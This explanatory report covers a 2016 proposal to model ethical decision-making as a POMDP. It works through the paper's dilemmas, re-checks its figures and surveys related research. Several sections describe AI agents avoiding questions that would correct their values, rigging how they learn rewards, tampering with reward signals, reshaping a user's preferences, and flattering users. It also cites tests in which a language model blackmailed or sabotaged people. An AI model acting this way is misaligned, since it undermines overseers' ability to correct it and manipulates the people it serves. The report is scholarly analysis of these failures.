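# Reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decision-making: the 2016 proposal by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman

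## The model: an agent that does not know which ethical objective is the right one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a program, can learn to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) used the mathematics of this field to describe an agent that should act ethically but does not know at first which ethical objective is the right one, and has to find out while it acts.

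Abel, MacGlashan and Littman worked at Brown University. They presented the paper on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona, at the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). David Abel completed a doctorate in computer science at Brown in 2020 and, according to Brown University Graduate School's *Alum Profile* (2021), also took a master's degree in philosophy there. Michael Littman had worked on the paper's central model before. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) had popularised it among AI researchers.

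Abel and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent, and precise enough to turn loose questions about ethical learning into problems researchers can work on. By "ideal" they mean an agent that makes the best possible use of what it knows, and they leave aside how anyone would build it. The paper closes with five open problems: approximating solutions that are too hard to compute exactly, dealing with other agents whose aims conflict (game theory), deciding who should teach the agent, making its behaviour interpretable to people, and formally describing the "singularity", a hypothesised runaway growth of machine intelligence.

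The singularity suited the occasion, though it may seem out of place in that list. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists the talk in the same session as one by the computer scientist Toby Walsh on why the singularity may never happen. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, described Walsh's talk as perhaps the most contested of the day. Abel and colleagues thought most such discussion was too abstract and that ambiguous wording hid the assumptions behind it.

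### States, actions and rewards

Suppose someone decides every morning whether to water a houseplant. In the model's vocabulary, the *state* is the condition of the soil, which can be dry, moist or waterlogged. The *actions* are watering the plant and leaving it alone. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, for example 1 for watering dry soil, 1 for leaving moist soil alone and −2 for watering waterlogged soil. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "water when the soil is dry, otherwise leave it".

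The plant's owner also has to decide how much tomorrow matters compared with today. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after. Any value below 1 keeps the total finite even if the mornings go on forever. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discounted total as the undiscounted total the agent should expect if each step has a 1 − γ chance of being the last.

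Together these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the agent always knows the current state but may be unsure what its action will lead to. An MDP is written as the tuple (S, A, R, T, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function, T the transition function and γ the discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if the soil is moist today, how it became moist does not affect what happens next.

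Several algorithms provably learn to act almost optimally in MDPs, with high probability, after a number of interactions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues take this as a sign that treating ethical dilemmas as decision processes is a reasonable aim. They then give up this guarantee by dropping the MDP's assumption that the agent observes the full state, because an agent that deals with people cannot directly observe what they want and believe.

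### When the agent cannot see the state

Now suppose the plant is in a deep pot and its owner can see only the leaves. Leaves droop both when the soil is too dry and when it is waterlogged, so the owner has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation. It is the tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, Ω, O), whose first five parts are those of an MDP. Ω (omega) is the set of possible observations, which here are drooping leaves and firm leaves. The observation function O gives the probability of each observation, given the action taken and the resulting hidden state.

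The agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule. If the owner thinks dry and waterlogged soil are equally likely, and leaves droop 80% of the time in dry soil and 40% of the time in waterlogged soil, then seeing the leaves droop raises the probability of dry soil to 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds. When the action can also change the state, the agent first uses T to calculate how likely each resulting state is, then weights those probabilities by O in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past that is useful for its next decision, so the agent does not need to remember anything else.

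The owner could also push a finger into the soil to feel how moist it is. This does nothing for the plant, but it may be the best action because it helps the owner choose a better next one. A POMDP needs no special category for such actions. Any action can both affect the world and provide information, and the agent accounts for both in a single calculation. The *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts.

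The agent's objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | π, b]

Here s_t is the hidden state at step t, a_t is the action the policy selects at that step, b is the initial belief, and E is the expected value. A policy in a POMDP maps the whole history of observations to an action, since a single observation may reveal little about the state. For a short problem, one can find the expected value by hand by working out the reward the policy would collect from each possible starting state, multiplying each figure by the probability that b gives to that state, and adding the results. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger problems, which Abel and colleagues leave to approximation methods.

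Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If the agent thinks both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, opening either has an expected value of −45, so listening is better. After one growl from the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the same side, it is about 97% sure, and the value of opening the other door rises to roughly 6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two growls.

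### Moving ethics into the hidden state

In the tiger problem, the hidden fact is an animal's position, but the same mathematics also works for hidden facts that are not physical. Abel and colleagues assume that there is one "true" objective that the agent should maximise but cannot see directly. They call it the *ethical utility function* and make it part of the hidden state.

One can spell the step out by writing each hidden state as a pair (w, u), where w is the condition of the world and u is the ethical utility function that happens to be the true one. The reward function is then simply

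R((w, u), a) = u(w, a)

The reward function R gives each action the value that the true ethical utility function assigns to it. The agent knows R completely, and R never changes, but the agent does not know which pair (w, u) it is in. Learning something about ethics shifts its belief towards some pairs and away from others, exactly as learning something about the world does.

The agent therefore learns about ethics and about the world together, and a single observation can inform both. Suppose a household robot starts to vacuum and sees a parent quietly close the bedroom door. This is evidence that a child is asleep and that the parent cares more about quiet than about a clean floor. In the POMDP, the agent holds one belief about both facts and values and revises it with one update rule, so it doesn't have to divide the evidence between separate accounts of each.

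In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted. Abel and colleagues answer that this applies only to an agent that does not know the reward function and tries to maximise the reward events it perceives. An agent that knows R uses it to judge its plans, so it gains nothing by faking a signal. This answer is sound for the agent they define, because that agent's reward depends on the hidden state. The agent cannot make an action right by arranging to be told that it is right, provided that O correctly describes how such messages arise.

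If the designers misjudge how people's words and behaviour relate to the true ethical utility function, the agent will confidently act on a wrong conclusion, even if the evidence is sound. The designers must also list the candidate functions in advance, at least implicitly, because the agent can never learn to favour a candidate that starts with zero probability. Abel and colleagues call modelling these two things a critical component, and suggest borrowing from existing work on learning from human demonstrations, feedback and language.

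Abel, MacGlashan and Littman do not say what would make one ethical utility function the true one. Their abstract mentions the desires, goals and preferences of other people, and in their first example the agent finds out which function is right by asking a companion. This will not satisfy a reader who thinks that people's preferences can themselves be unethical. The formalism works with any answer, though, as long as some fact determines the reward and the agent can observe evidence of that fact.

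### Cake or Death

Armstrong (2015) devised the first of the paper's two test problems in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and named it after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right.

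As a POMDP, the problem has three states: "cake" (baking is right), "death" (killing is right) and "end". Baking and killing both lead to "end". Asking leaves the state unchanged and always produces a true answer. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. Everything else, including asking, earns 0. After baking or killing, the agent receives only an empty observation, so it never finds out whether it chose well.

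Abel and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | Reward if baking is right | Reward if killing is right | Expected value at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the answer indicates | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking first is the best policy. The value of information is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the gain over the best the agent could do without an answer.

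This result does not depend on the even split. If p is the probability that baking is right, baking at once is worth p, killing at once is worth 3(1 − p), and asking first is worth the sum of the two, so asking is best unless the agent is already certain. The ranking of baking and killing is much more sensitive to the probabilities and rewards. Killing at once is better than baking at once until the agent is more than 75% sure that baking is right, and that threshold is so high only because the problem attaches no penalty to killing people wrongly. With a penalty of 3 for that mistake, killing at once would be worth 0 at even odds, less than baking, while asking would still be worth 2.

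Two other features of the set-up favour asking. The paper's calculation applies no discount, so delay does not reduce the reward. If rewards one step later counted for γ times as much, asking first would be worth 2γ, and an agent with γ below 0.75 would do better, by its own measure, to kill at once. The companion is also infallible. If the answer were right only 70% of the time and the agent could ask only once, following the answer would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 from killing at once. The agent would kill even after hearing "cake", because a 30% chance of earning 3 is worth more than a 70% chance of earning 1. The sensible behaviour in the original problem therefore depends on both the POMDP and a perfectly reliable source of ethical truth that the agent can consult without losing reward.

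The paper presents Cake or Death and its second dilemma under the heading "Experiments", but both are small calculations with a handful of states, three policies worth comparing, and sums that fit on a page. Abel and colleagues released code for defining and solving the two problems, but they trained no system and tested nothing on people. The term "reinforcement learning" also applies loosely here. By the paper's definition, a POMDP poses a reinforcement learning problem when the agent does not fully know the transition function. In Cake or Death, the agent knows from the start what every action does and what every answer would mean. It only has to learn which of two states it is in, which it can do by asking a single question.

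## Two designs the paper rejects: fixed rules and an objective that changes

Abel and colleagues propose the hidden objective to avoid problems in earlier designs. Most of those designs give an agent its ethical rules before it acts, so it has nothing left to learn about what is right. Armstrong's 2015 design lets the agent learn this, but in some situations the agent scores higher on its own objective by not learning.

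### Rules written in advance

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a small humanoid robot that can refuse spoken commands. Before accepting a command, the robot should check five things: that it knows how to do the task, that it is physically able to, that it can do it now, that its social role obliges it to, and that doing it violates no norm. An inference rule covers the last two:

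obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the outcome the speaker wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave φ undone. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain reserved ones. The robot is permitted to leave φ undone if φ might harm anyone, including the robot.

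In the demonstration, a person tells the robot, standing at the edge of a surface, to walk forward. The robot's sonar detects nothing to stand on, so the robot replies that there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the command, the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this and walks at the next command. Briggs and Scheutz had written the safety rule to allow exceptions, so the robot could take in a new fact in the middle of a task without any change to the rule.

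In work from 2005 and 2006, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello wrote ethical codes in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, using a version by the philosopher John Horty that covers several agents and their actions. Abel and colleagues say this work left open how a robot should reason when people ignore the obligations it has deduced for them. They write that their own approach will not have this limitation, although they also list conflict with agents who act unethically among their open problems.

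MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2006, is partly learned. It starts from a list of *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Its designers supply past dilemmas with the decisions people made, and the program infers which duties outrank which. It then recommends what to do in new cases.

In the same year, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible. (Abel and colleagues call Guarini "Marcello", apparently mistaking the first name for the surname.) The network can classify new dilemmas, but people can't easily tell what rules it has learned. It is also very sensitive to the mix of training examples. If one actor appears in them more often than another, the network may learn different ethical rules for the two.

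Abel and colleagues object mainly that none of the four combines learning about ethics with acting. Such an agent cannot learn a new norm while acting, or choose actions in a way that accounts for its uncertainty about which norm is right.

### How far the complaint holds

The complaint is fair to the two logical systems as built. A robot cannot reason about a norm missing from its knowledge base, and the obligation rule cannot represent being 60% sure that an obligation exists. MedEthEx and Guarini's network do learn, but only from cases that people have prepared. They cannot decide whether a question is worth asking because they do not choose their own actions.

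The POMDP agent also depends on its designers, who must supply the candidate utility functions and the observation function in advance. But it assigns a probability to each candidate, which lets it calculate the value of asking a question.

Rules are also easier to inspect. When Briggs and Scheutz's robot objects that walking forward is unsafe, a programmer can trace the objection to a sensor reading and a line of logic. Abel and colleagues criticise Guarini's neural network for being opaque, yet they list interpretability as an unsolved problem for their own POMDP agent, which in this respect looks closer to the network than to the rules. They suggest that the agent could describe the consequences it predicts and how it thinks people value them, but they know of no algorithm that puts this into compact, understandable words.

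Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, at Tufts University, replied directly to the 2016 paper in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017). They argue that norms written in logic can still be learned. An agent could use grammatical inference to work out a finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others) from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The automaton would represent the norm. They concede that this remains difficult, and they do not demonstrate it. Even if it worked, the agent would not necessarily have a measure of its doubt about the norm it had learned.

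Arnold and colleagues also question what an agent can learn by watching people. Abel and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, as one way to fill in their model. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who can buy a trinket worth 60 for 30, or steal it and risk a punishment of 100. Buying it is worth 30, and stealing it is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is worth more whenever that chance is below 30%. An agent that learns its values from such a shopper will learn to shoplift. A POMDP agent could avoid this if its designers gave it an observation function that allowed for people behaving badly.

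Arnold and colleagues prefer a hybrid in which the agent maximises reward only among the policies that best satisfy explicit norms. In their example, an agent on a small grid can reach two goal squares, but a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the agent learns to go to the other.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, went further and built a prototype that learns its norms from feedback. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may meet people or see someone who has fallen into the water. At first it may ignore a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a default rule that it must rescue a person in the water unless something overrides that obligation. Further feedback teaches it which obligation takes priority when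 it can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge.

This weakens the claim that rule-based agents cannot learn new norms, though the judge in the experiments was itself a rule-based program. It does less to address ethical uncertainty, because the agent ranks its reasons but does not give each a probability of being correct. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a possible weakness.

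Abel and colleagues also expected that fixed principles would sometimes fail to generalise to new situations. There is now evidence on this from language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

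Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma, matched the best results from training on scenarios like the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications.

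These results count against a general claim that principles written in advance cannot carry over to new cases. They do not support the logical systems, because a language model interprets its principles through a neural network that is as hard to inspect as Guarini's. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorise its constitution without internalising it.

### Norms that depend on the past

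Arnold and colleagues make a more technical objection that also applies to the POMDP. Suppose a robot carries dishes between a kitchen and a dining room through a corridor. Each time it enters the corridor, it should continue to the room it didn't just leave. If the state includes only the robot's location, any reward function has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the corridor. A robot with such a policy might reach the dining room once and then move back and forth between there and the corridor forever. Arnold and colleagues give an abstract three-state problem with this structure.

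The designers can fix this by adding the robot's previous location to the state. But Arnold and colleagues point out that the state would have to contain the robot's whole history to cover every conceivable norm. The robot would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it learned on one occasion to another. To include only the relevant history, the designers would need to know beforehand what is relevant, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

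Abel and Littman later helped prove a more general result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), they studied which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward function, which ignores everything before the current step. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward function can express. In one example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in that same direction.

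A requirement of equal treatment shows why. Suppose a robot meets two children in turn and gives each an apple or a biscuit. Either is fine, but both children must get the same. If the state records only which child is present, the total reward is the reward for the first gift plus the reward for the second. The totals for apple–apple and biscuit–biscuit then have the same sum as the totals for apple–biscuit and biscuit–apple, because each pair of outcomes includes every possible gift to each child once. The two fair outcomes therefore cannot both score higher than the two unfair ones.

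Again, adding the first child's gift to the state solves the problem. The theorem covers only finite environments and rewards that don't depend on history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. The difficulty extends beyond contrived cases. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no such reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single function working in all of them, which complicates the design of an agent meant to pursue one ethical objective across environments.

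*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers three more kinds of task: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The 2016 claim that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent therefore depends heavily on what the designers include in the state.

### Armstrong's Bayesian agent

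The other design that Abel and colleagues reject is a Bayesian utility maximiser. A utility function here is any rule that scores outcomes, and it could give the highest score to keeping promises, so they are not arguing against utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges actions by the well-being they produce.

Armstrong has the agent choose the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

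Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) means that u is the correct one. For each world, the agent averages the candidates' scores, weighted by how likely each candidate is to be correct in that world. It then averages over worlds, weighted by how likely each world is if the agent takes action a. A "world" is everything that happens, including any question the agent asks and the answer it gets.

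Armstrong first describes a naive version of this agent, which results from the common mistake of replacing P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a). This agent scores every future using the probabilities it has now. In Cake or Death, an agent split evenly between the two values expects that asking will lead it to bake one cake or kill three people, with equal probability. The cake is worth 0.5 by its present values and the deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1. Killing three people without asking is worth 1.5. The agent does not ask, because it expects its future self to act on values it does not yet hold.

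The unmodified formula avoids this problem because the agent scores each world by the values that are correct in that world. Armstrong works through the same case in an earlier blog post, *Cake, or death!*, and finds that asking is worth 2 under that formula, as it is in the POMDP.

The agent can still fail in a more sophisticated way. Suppose it has worked out that its programmer would answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and killing three people is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to make sure it heard "cake".

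| Version of Cake or Death | Ask first | Best without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive version, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| Armstrong's formula, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Armstrong's formula, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| POMDP, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1 |

### Why the POMDP agent does not avoid the question

In the POMDP, the correct utility function is a hidden fact, fixed before the agent acts. The agent judges each possible future by the function that is correct in that future, which prevents the naive failure. The POMDP also prevents the sophisticated failure, because the companion's answer depends on that hidden fact. If the agent is certain that a truthful companion would say "cake", it must already be certain that baking is right. Killing is then worth 0 and baking 1, whether or not the agent asks.

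More generally, no action can shift the agent's belief in a direction it can predict. Let b(u) be its present belief that u is correct. If it takes action a and sees observation o, its new belief is P(u | a, o). The average new belief over all the observations it might see is

Σ_o P(o | a) P(u | a, o) = Σ_o P(u, o | a) = P(u | a) = b(u)

The last step holds because the action cannot change which function is correct. In Cake or Death, asking can move the belief from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average stays at 0.5.

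Armstrong had already stated this condition, which he called "conservation of expected ethics", but he found that it is not quite enough. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the moral option, and the agent can make either three of the easier one or one of the harder one. It will learn which is easier before it acts, so it plans to make three of that one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the harder option is the moral one, cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the average belief does not change. But hearing the statement would reduce the agent's expected utility to 1, so the agent avoids hearing it. Armstrong's solution is to require that the average belief also stay the same given any particular fact, such as "cake is easy". The POMDP meets this stronger condition for facts that the agent cannot affect, because the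 agent holds a single joint belief about facts and values.

Armstrong thought an agent that met the stronger condition would be safe from these failures, but he did not know how to design one and suspected the condition might be too strict to be useful. He therefore turned to an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, a correction cancels what it expects to gain from v and credits it with what it would have expected from u. The agent then has no reason to resist the change. Abel and colleagues object that it has no reason to seek the change either, so it is not motivated to learn what is ethical.

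The POMDP shows how to build the agent that Armstrong could not see how to build. The agent starts with one probability distribution over facts and values together and updates it by Bayes' rule. A reader had suggested much of this in the comments on *Cake, or death!*. The reader noted that the problem seems to go away if a "world" specifies what would happen under every strategy. The programmer's answer is then part of the world even if the agent never asks for it.

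### When people can change what the agent learns

The guarantee fails if the agent's actions can affect what counts as correct. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on background facts, which the agent discovers. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with.

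Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, because both parents will give the same answer. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Now suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child will still ask her and collect 9, even though the deduction is a pure loss under both reward functions.

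Keeping the average belief fixed does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

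Armstrong and colleagues also reproduced the sophisticated failure in a simulation. An agent on a grid could collect money to the north or a stethoscope to the south, and both parents were certain to say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the agent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. It learned to collect the money without asking. Its expected score was 4.9 by its own measure, but its true score was −0.1. A second agent, whose reward depended on what the mother would say if the agent followed a fixed default policy, went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Such a reward makes the learning process uninfluenceable, because the agent cannot change what would have happened under the default policy.

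Abel and colleagues' ideal agent is uninfluenceable as long as nothing it does changes the ethical utility function. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to guarantee that an agent is uninfluenceable must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Under Abel and colleagues' proposal, designers don't have to fix the agent's norms beforehand, but they still have to fix how it learns them. If they later step in to correct a mistake in the observation function, the guarantee no longer covers what the agent might do to invite or prevent the correction.

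Human preferences may also change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP so that an action can change a person's reward function as well as the state of the world. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. An agent that maximises Bob's satisfaction by his preferences at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. An agent that always uses his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one.

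Adding Bob's preferences to the state, much as Abel and colleagues add the ethical utility function, does not settle which of his preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the agent so cautious that it does nothing in many settings. Abel and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming a single true objective. That assumption is much easier to defend for ethical facts that nobody can change than for the "desires, goals, and preferences of other people" mentioned in their abstract.

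Later work applies the same concern to chatbots. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what its users want in ways that harm their long-term well-being. It cites flattery and excessive agreement as existing examples. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences.

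*Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps a hidden true reward, defined as a person's well-being over time, which the system must estimate from behaviour, feedback and language. It adds limits based on people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own wants and beliefs may change. The system may pursue its estimate of the reward only through policies that respect those limits. This structure is close to the mix of learned rewards and explicit norms that Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2017.

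## The Burning Room: when asking is worth its cost

Unlike Cake or Death, the paper's second dilemma, the Burning Room, penalizes the agent for asking, so the agent has to decide whether an answer is worth the penalty. Abel and colleagues devised the problem themselves, partly inspired by Briggs and Scheutz's robot at the edge of a surface. A person wants an object from a room that may be on fire and sends a robot to fetch it. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. The owner would probably rather keep the robot safe if the object is a can of soda, but would probably want it to take the risk if the object is a beloved pet.

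A state consists of five yes-or-no facts: whether the room is on fire, whether the fire has destroyed the robot, whether it has destroyed the object, whether the owner cares more about the robot than the object, and whether the object has reached the owner safely. The robot can take a short route, take a long route, or ask the owner which matters more and get a true answer. If the room is on fire, the short route leads through the fire and has a 0.7 chance of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the fire, but there is a 0.05 chance that the fire destroys the object before the robot arrives.

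| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Object arrives safely by the short route | 10 |
| Object arrives safely by the long route | 6 |
| Fire destroys the object | −10 |
| Fire destroys the robot, and the owner prefers the object | −5 |
| Fire destroys the robot, and the owner prefers the robot | −20 |
| Robot asks | −0.5 |

Without a fire, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 6, so the robot has nothing to ask about. With a fire, the paper gives the long route a value of 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. The short route is worth −11 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.5 if the owner prefers the object. Asking first and then taking the better route is worth −0.5 + 5.7γ or −0.5 + 6.5γ respectively. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire and take the short route if there isn't. (The robot must know about the fire from the start, because the only observations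 in the model are the owner's two possible answers and an empty one.)

### Checking the published values

This report adds a check that is not in the paper. The owner's preference affects only the penalty for losing the robot, which is 15 larger if the owner prefers the robot. The two values for the short route should therefore differ by 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and by at most 15 even if the fire always destroyed the robot, but the published values differ by 17.5.

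The values 6.5 and −11 seem to rest on different assumptions about what happens to the object when the robot burns. The first equals 10 − 0.7 × 5, which includes the full reward for delivery even if the fire destroys the robot. The second equals 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which includes that reward only if the robot survives. The value for the long route, 5.7, has a smaller error. It equals 0.95 × 6, which omits the penalty of 10 for the 5% of cases in which the object burns. Including that penalty gives 5.2.

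The table below shows the values with a fire and no discount (γ = 1), first as published and then under each assumption applied consistently.

| Policy | Published | Object survives the robot's loss | Object not delivered if the robot burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Short route, owner prefers robot | −11 | −4 | −11 |
| Short route, owner prefers object | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
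| Ask, then take the better route, at 50–50 | 5.6 | 5.35 | 4.7 |

The paper states no initial belief for this dilemma, although the best policy depends on it. Let q be the probability that the owner prefers the object. With the published values, asking is best only if q is between 0.625 and 0.970. At even odds, the long route is better than asking, by 5.7 to 5.6. The best policy is then to take the long route if there is a fire and the short route otherwise. Abel and colleagues set this policy aside in a footnote as one of two uninteresting ones.

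The margins are narrow because an answer is only useful if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the answers "robot" and "object" are equally likely. If there is a fire, a robot that can't ask will take the long route. Hearing "robot" wouldn't change that, but hearing "object" would send it by the short route, which gains 0.8 on the published values. Asking therefore gains 0.4 on average, which is less than its penalty of 0.5.

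If the object survives the robot's loss, the gain rises to 1.3, so at even odds the question is worth 0.65. Asking is then best, by 5.35 to 5.2, as it is for any q between about 0.38 and 0.95. If the robot can't deliver the object once it burns, the long route is better whatever the owner prefers, so asking is never best. Asking also postpones the rescue by a step, so on the published values it is never best if γ is below about 0.96.

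An independent version of the problem supports the reading in which the object survives. In *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, van Otterlo (2017) wrote the Burning Room as a program in a probabilistic logic language, with a 50% chance of fire and a 50% chance of each preference. The long route scored 5.6, the short route 5.625 and asking 7.675, which are exactly the scores that the corrected values give. Van Otterlo says in a footnote that these scores differ from the original figures because of a minor difference in interpreting what happens if the robot is damaged.

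That comparison greatly overstates the benefit of asking, because the asking policy reacts to the fire and the other two policies ignore it. A robot that never asks, but takes the long route in a fire and the short route otherwise, would score 7.6. The owner's answer adds only 0.075 to that score.

### What happens when asking costs too much

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the statistician I. J. Good with showing in 1967 that, under broad conditions, costless evidence cannot lower expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to refuse it. The paper also proves a similar result for agents that pause to refine their own values. Good's result is enough for Abel and colleagues' agent, because that agent's uncertainty about values is uncertainty about a hidden fact. When evidence has a cost, the agent has to weigh that cost against the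 benefit.

Abel and colleagues present this as a safety feature. They write that an agent that avoids harmful ways of learning would not perform "horrible medical experiments" on people to find out whether such experiments are highly unethical.

If the penalty for asking is too high, the agent takes whichever action looks best given its current beliefs. In Cake or Death, that action can be killing. Asking there is worth 0.5 more than killing at once, so the agent kills without asking if the penalty for asking is more than 0.5. Van Otterlo found the same in a version with seven potential victims, where killing became the best action when the penalty was 20.

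The formalism does not rule out the experiments either. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that experimenting on people is wrong, and that each experiment scores −100 if it is. One experiment would settle the question, and if experiments are permissible, the agent can run a research programme worth 10,000. The first experiment has an expected loss of 99 and an expected gain of 100, so the agent carries it out. With a penalty of 1,000, it would not. The claim therefore holds only if the designers gave enough probability to a utility function that penalises the experiments heavily enough, which means that most of the protection comes from ethical judgements they made before the agent learned anything.

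In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object to Cake or Death on related grounds. In the state where killing is right, the model implies that killing three people is morally best. They compare the model's agent to one that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or commit suicide, asks, and then does as it is told. They credit the 2016 paper for including a "true" ethical utility function, which gives a standard for calling an action right or wrong. But they think the learned policy is only incidentally moral, since the agent chooses it for its expected reward.

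This last criticism seems too strong, because the reward in the model is the action's ethical value, which the agent can only estimate. The example itself is harder to defend, because a designer who assigns a 50% chance to killing people being right has made the agent dangerous even before it asks any questions.

### Comparing the scales of moral theories

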